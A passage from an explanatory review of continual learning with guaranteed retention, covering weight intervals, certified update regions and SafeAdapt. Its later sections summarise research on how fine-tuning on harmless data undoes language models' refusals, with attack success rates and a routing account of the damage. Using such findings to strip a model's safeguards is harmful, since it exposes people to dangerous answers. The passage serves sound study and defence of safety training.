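where η is the step size, σ² the variance of the noise, t the number of steps and r the number of protected directions. With a step size of 0.01, a variance of 1, ten directions and an error of 1°, the loss is about 0.15 after a million steps and 0.30 after two million. A better estimate slows this forgetting, but only an exact one stops it.

Wołczyk and colleagues guarantee retention by giving each weight an interval instead of a single value. Together the intervals form a box in the space of weights. For each training example, the method passes the intervals through the network layer by layer to find the lowest score the right answer could get and the highest score any wrong answer could get. If the first score is higher than the second, every setting of the weights in the box classifies that example correctly. The box for each new task must lie inside the box for the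 one before, so the example is still classified correctly after later tasks are learned.

In one run on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the network classified 95.3% of the first task's examples correctly. With a box that protects 95% of those correct answers, its accuracy on the first task can't fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, whatever it learns later. This floor applies to the training examples, not to new pictures. During training the researchers estimate the worst case from recent batches, so the figure is exact only if someone recomputes it over the whole training set.

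A box often leaves out much of a solution set. Suppose tasks A and B both allow an error of 0.1. The weights that solve both fill a slanted parallelogram around (1, 2) with an area of 0.04. The largest box inside it has sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.01, so the learner loses three quarters of the shared solutions. In the equivalent problem with ten weights, the largest box holds one ten-billionth of the shared solutions.

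The method must also store two extra numbers per weight. It excludes batch normalisation, a common type of layer that relies on running averages, because later data would change these averages unpredictably. The table gives average accuracy after five tasks on handwritten digits for the interval method, the best of the other methods compared, and joint training.

| What the network knows | Weight intervals | Best other method | Joint training |
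|---|---|---|---|
| the task | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| the kind of problem, but not the task | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| neither, so it must choose among all ten digits | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

The methods without a guarantee also did badly in the last row, so the guarantee is not the main reason for the poor result. But a network can have a guaranteed minimum performance on old skills and still be mediocre overall.

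*InTAct* (2025) puts the intervals on neuron activity instead. The weights can then change as long as the network's responses within the protected ranges of activity stay the same. Its stability theorem applies layer by layer and only within those ranges.

### Certifying an update before it happens

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines the guarantee more generally. It calls an update procedure safe if the model's average error on some property stays below a chosen limit for every data set that could come next. The model must already meet the limit, because the next data set might be empty and leave the model unchanged. A procedure that never changes the weights satisfies this definition, so the definition alone does not guarantee that the model learns anything new.

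To leave room for learning, they search for the largest region around the current weights in which they can certify every setting. Any training method can then propose an update, and the procedure moves the result to the nearest point in the region. For a sequence of tasks, the procedure keeps the weights within every task's region. They allow slanted regions as well as boxes, and in the two-weight example a slanted region could cover the whole parallelogram. The largest region is not always the most useful, since it may extend mostly in directions that no later task needs.

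This certificate holds even if someone chooses the new training data maliciously, because every update still ends inside the region. But it depends on the trainer carrying out that last step, and someone with their own copy of the weights can skip it.

A certificate also covers only what the designer wrote down. Suppose the commitment is that the output stays at or below 2 for every input (1, x) with x between 0 and 1, but the designer recorded only the input (1, 0). Learning task B within task A's null space moves the weights to (1, 2). The output for the recorded input is still 1, but the output for (1, x) is now 1 + 2x, which exceeds 2 for every x above one half. The written G was too large, because the full commitment requires both w₁ ≤ 2 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2. Task B requires w₁ + w₂ = 3, so no weights can satisfy both the full commitment and task B.

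### What a clean test establishes

A designer who can't list every input can test a sample. If the learner breaks its commitment on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 tests with no violations, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 0.03%. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still break its commitment about 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no violations.

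The calculation holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. People trying to make the learner misbehave choose inputs differently, and a new task may bring inputs that nobody thought to sample. The result also applies only to the weights the designer tested, so each update requires new tests.

One test of a certified region covers every update inside it, but the test uses only a finite set of examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a margin for sampling error to the average error they measure, and their guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate such a margin, it is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for accuracy on an old task, but it is a lot for a commitment that should never fail.

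Sampling is unnecessary if the designer can list every situation that matters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) takes this approach for learners trained by reward to choose actions. The designer labels an action in a given state unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a hazard. In every state that has an unsafe action, the learner's top-ranked action must be a safe one. The method computes a range for each weight so that this requirement holds whenever all the weights are within their ranges. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

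They tested it in two small grid worlds, one of them a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The learner adapted to a new version of each world and provably stayed safe in the old one. Elastic weight consolidation, which only discourages changes to important weights, lost the safe behaviour. The guarantee requires a complete list of unsafe actions, which is practical only when the states are few or can be grouped into a manageable number. It also applies only if the learner always takes its preferred action, because a learner that sometimes tries others at random can still walk into a hole.

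An alternative is a shield, a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions as the learner tries to take them. The learner can then learn anything, because the filter enforces the commitment. But the filter must always be running, and Anisimov and colleagues note that it can hide that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely.

### Why harmless training can undo refusals

A chatbot's refusals are a commitment that nobody can list in full. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and others then fine-tune those models, training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Several research groups have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few directions in the space of weights. In a model with a billion weights, a random update would have only about a millionth of its squared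 length in any given 1,000 directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. They start from a model that gives exactly the responses its developers want, and they measure damage by how far the probabilities of its responses drift from the original ones. For a small change Δ in the weights, the damage is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ. This has the same form as the formula for forgetting with fixed features. The Fisher information matrix F replaces the table of features and records how strongly each direction affects the responses. Their explanation has three conditions:

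1. The refusals are sensitive to a small number of directions and barely affected by the rest.
2. When fine-tuning starts, the gradient g of the new task is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

If H is the curvature matrix of the new task's loss, training for a short time t moves the weights by approximately

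−t g + ½ t² H g.

The first term has hardly any effect along the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term has an effect there of at least ½γt², by the third condition, where γ measures how strongly the gradient turns. The damage is half the square of this effect, or γ²t⁴/8. (Springer and colleagues include another factor for the sharpness of the sensitive directions, but their γ already contains it.) Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

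This can happen in a model with just two weights, w₁ and w₂. Suppose the commitment is that w₂ stays at 0, and the new task requires w₁(1 + w₂) to equal 1. At (0, 0), changing w₂ has no effect on the new task because w₁ is 0, so training at first changes only w₁. As w₁ grows, training starts to change w₂ too. After a short time t, w₁ is about t and w₂ about ½t², so half the squared error on the commitment is about t⁴/8. Training ends near (0.79, 0.27), although (1, 0) would have solved the task and kept the commitment.

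The result applies only to early training, and it assumes the coupling in the third condition. Springer and colleagues did not measure this coupling in a language model because doing so takes too much computation. If the gradient is only nearly perpendicular at the start, with an overlap of ε, their bound is also uninformative until t exceeds about 2ε/γ.

A larger gap in the proof is that the approximation ½ ΔᵀFΔ omits terms cubic in the change in the weights. That change is proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term the proof keeps.

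An example that is not in the paper shows that the three conditions make damage possible but do not guarantee it. Suppose a model's refusal score is w₁w₂, which must stay at 6, and the new task requires w₁² − w₂² to equal 0. The model starts at (2, 3). All three conditions hold, so the damage should grow as t⁴. But gradient training moves the weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 6 until they reach about (2.45, 2.45), so the refusal score never changes. The new task always pushes the weights along (w₁, −w₂), which is perpendicular to (w₂, w₁), the direction the refusal score is sensitive to. The path does bend towards the direction that was sensitive at the start, as Springer and colleagues predict. However, the sensitive direction also turns as the weights move. They argue that this turning adds only minor corrections, but here it cancels the damage entirely.

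### Protection that keeps up with the weights

The example is a case of a general result. Störk proves that if the weights always move within the old task's current null space, the old loss stays exactly constant in continuous time, because the outputs on the old inputs never change.

Protection fails if the method computes the null space once and never updates it. At (2, 3), the direction that leaves the refusal score unchanged is (2, −3). A learner that keeps moving in this fixed direction reaches (2 + 2s, 3 − 3s), where s is proportional to the distance moved, and its refusal score is 6(1 − s²). At s = 0.2 this is 5.76. Half the squared error is 18s⁴, so the error again grows as the fourth power of s. Springer and colleagues are therefore right to warn that defences which project updates away from the sensitive directions found at the start will fail unless they follow those directions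 as they move.

Real training takes finite steps, so even a method that recomputes the null space each time will drift a little. Taking ten steps of s = 0.02 and recomputing the direction each time brings the score to 5.976, a tenth of the error from the single long step. Smaller steps reduce the error further but take more computation.

For a language model, the harder problem is choosing the inputs. The method preserves the old loss on the requests it uses to compute the null space, but not necessarily on dangerous requests missing from that set, for the same reason that keeping the output for (1, 0) did not guarantee the output for (1, 1).

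Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models and had a third model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but LLaMA-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When the LLaMA model was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, its rating was 1.10, which doesn't fit their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

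They found that the total change in the weights usually overlapped more with the sensitive directions when fine-tuning did more harm, though not for LoRA adapters. This overlap shows where the weights ended up, but it does not test whether curvature took them there or whether the damage grew as t⁴.

### Where the refusals go

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked more closely at what fine-tuning damages. They took two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned each version on harmless general instructions. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer:

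| Model | Before | 100 examples | 100, LoRA adapter | 5,000 examples | 5,000, LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
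| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid the refusals of every version. Adapters limited the damage, but they protected less as the number of examples grew. After 5,000 examples, every version with an adapter gave more unsafe answers than it had before fine-tuning, so restricting how a model can change does not by itself guarantee that it will keep a commitment.

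One existing explanation for the collapse is that some harmless examples pull the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that pulled least in that direction. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, the attack success rate was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. The rate didn't fall below 52% in any version, so the choice of examples affects how bad the collapse is but doesn't prevent it.

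They propose that safety training teaches a model to route its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this route near the output while leaving the representation mostly intact. Their first evidence is the sharpness of the Fisher matrix in each layer, which measures how strongly the layer's most sensitive direction affects the responses. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the sharpness for refusals in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2. The corresponding factor was 1.2 in a comparison model trained to answer science questions.

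The rise in sharpness may be a symptom of weakened refusals rather than their cause. Sharpness is computed from the gradients of the probability that the model gives to a refusal. These gradients are tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow as refusals become less likely. We would therefore expect any change that weakened refusals to raise sharpness.

They also compared the model's internal signals for refusing and complying. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up higher. When the researchers replaced the last layer's activity at the start of the answer with that of the undamaged model, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

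Replacing the last layer's activity was bound to restore most of the preference, because that activity almost completely determines the next word. The same replacement in earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. In those cases, the fine-tuned model's later layers received a healthy internal state and still turned it towards compliance, which points to damage near the output.

In some models, the damage went beyond refusals, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively limited. With 256 safety examples, the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%, but the corresponding Llama model's score fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Both models are medium-sized, and nobody has yet shown that the same account holds for much larger ones.

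The strongest evidence for the routing account is how easily the refusals came back. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. For the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, starting the answer with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. As in the early experiments on relearning, much of what seemed lost was still there. For a commitment, however, quick repair is weaker than retention, because the model breaks its commitment until someone notices and repairs it.
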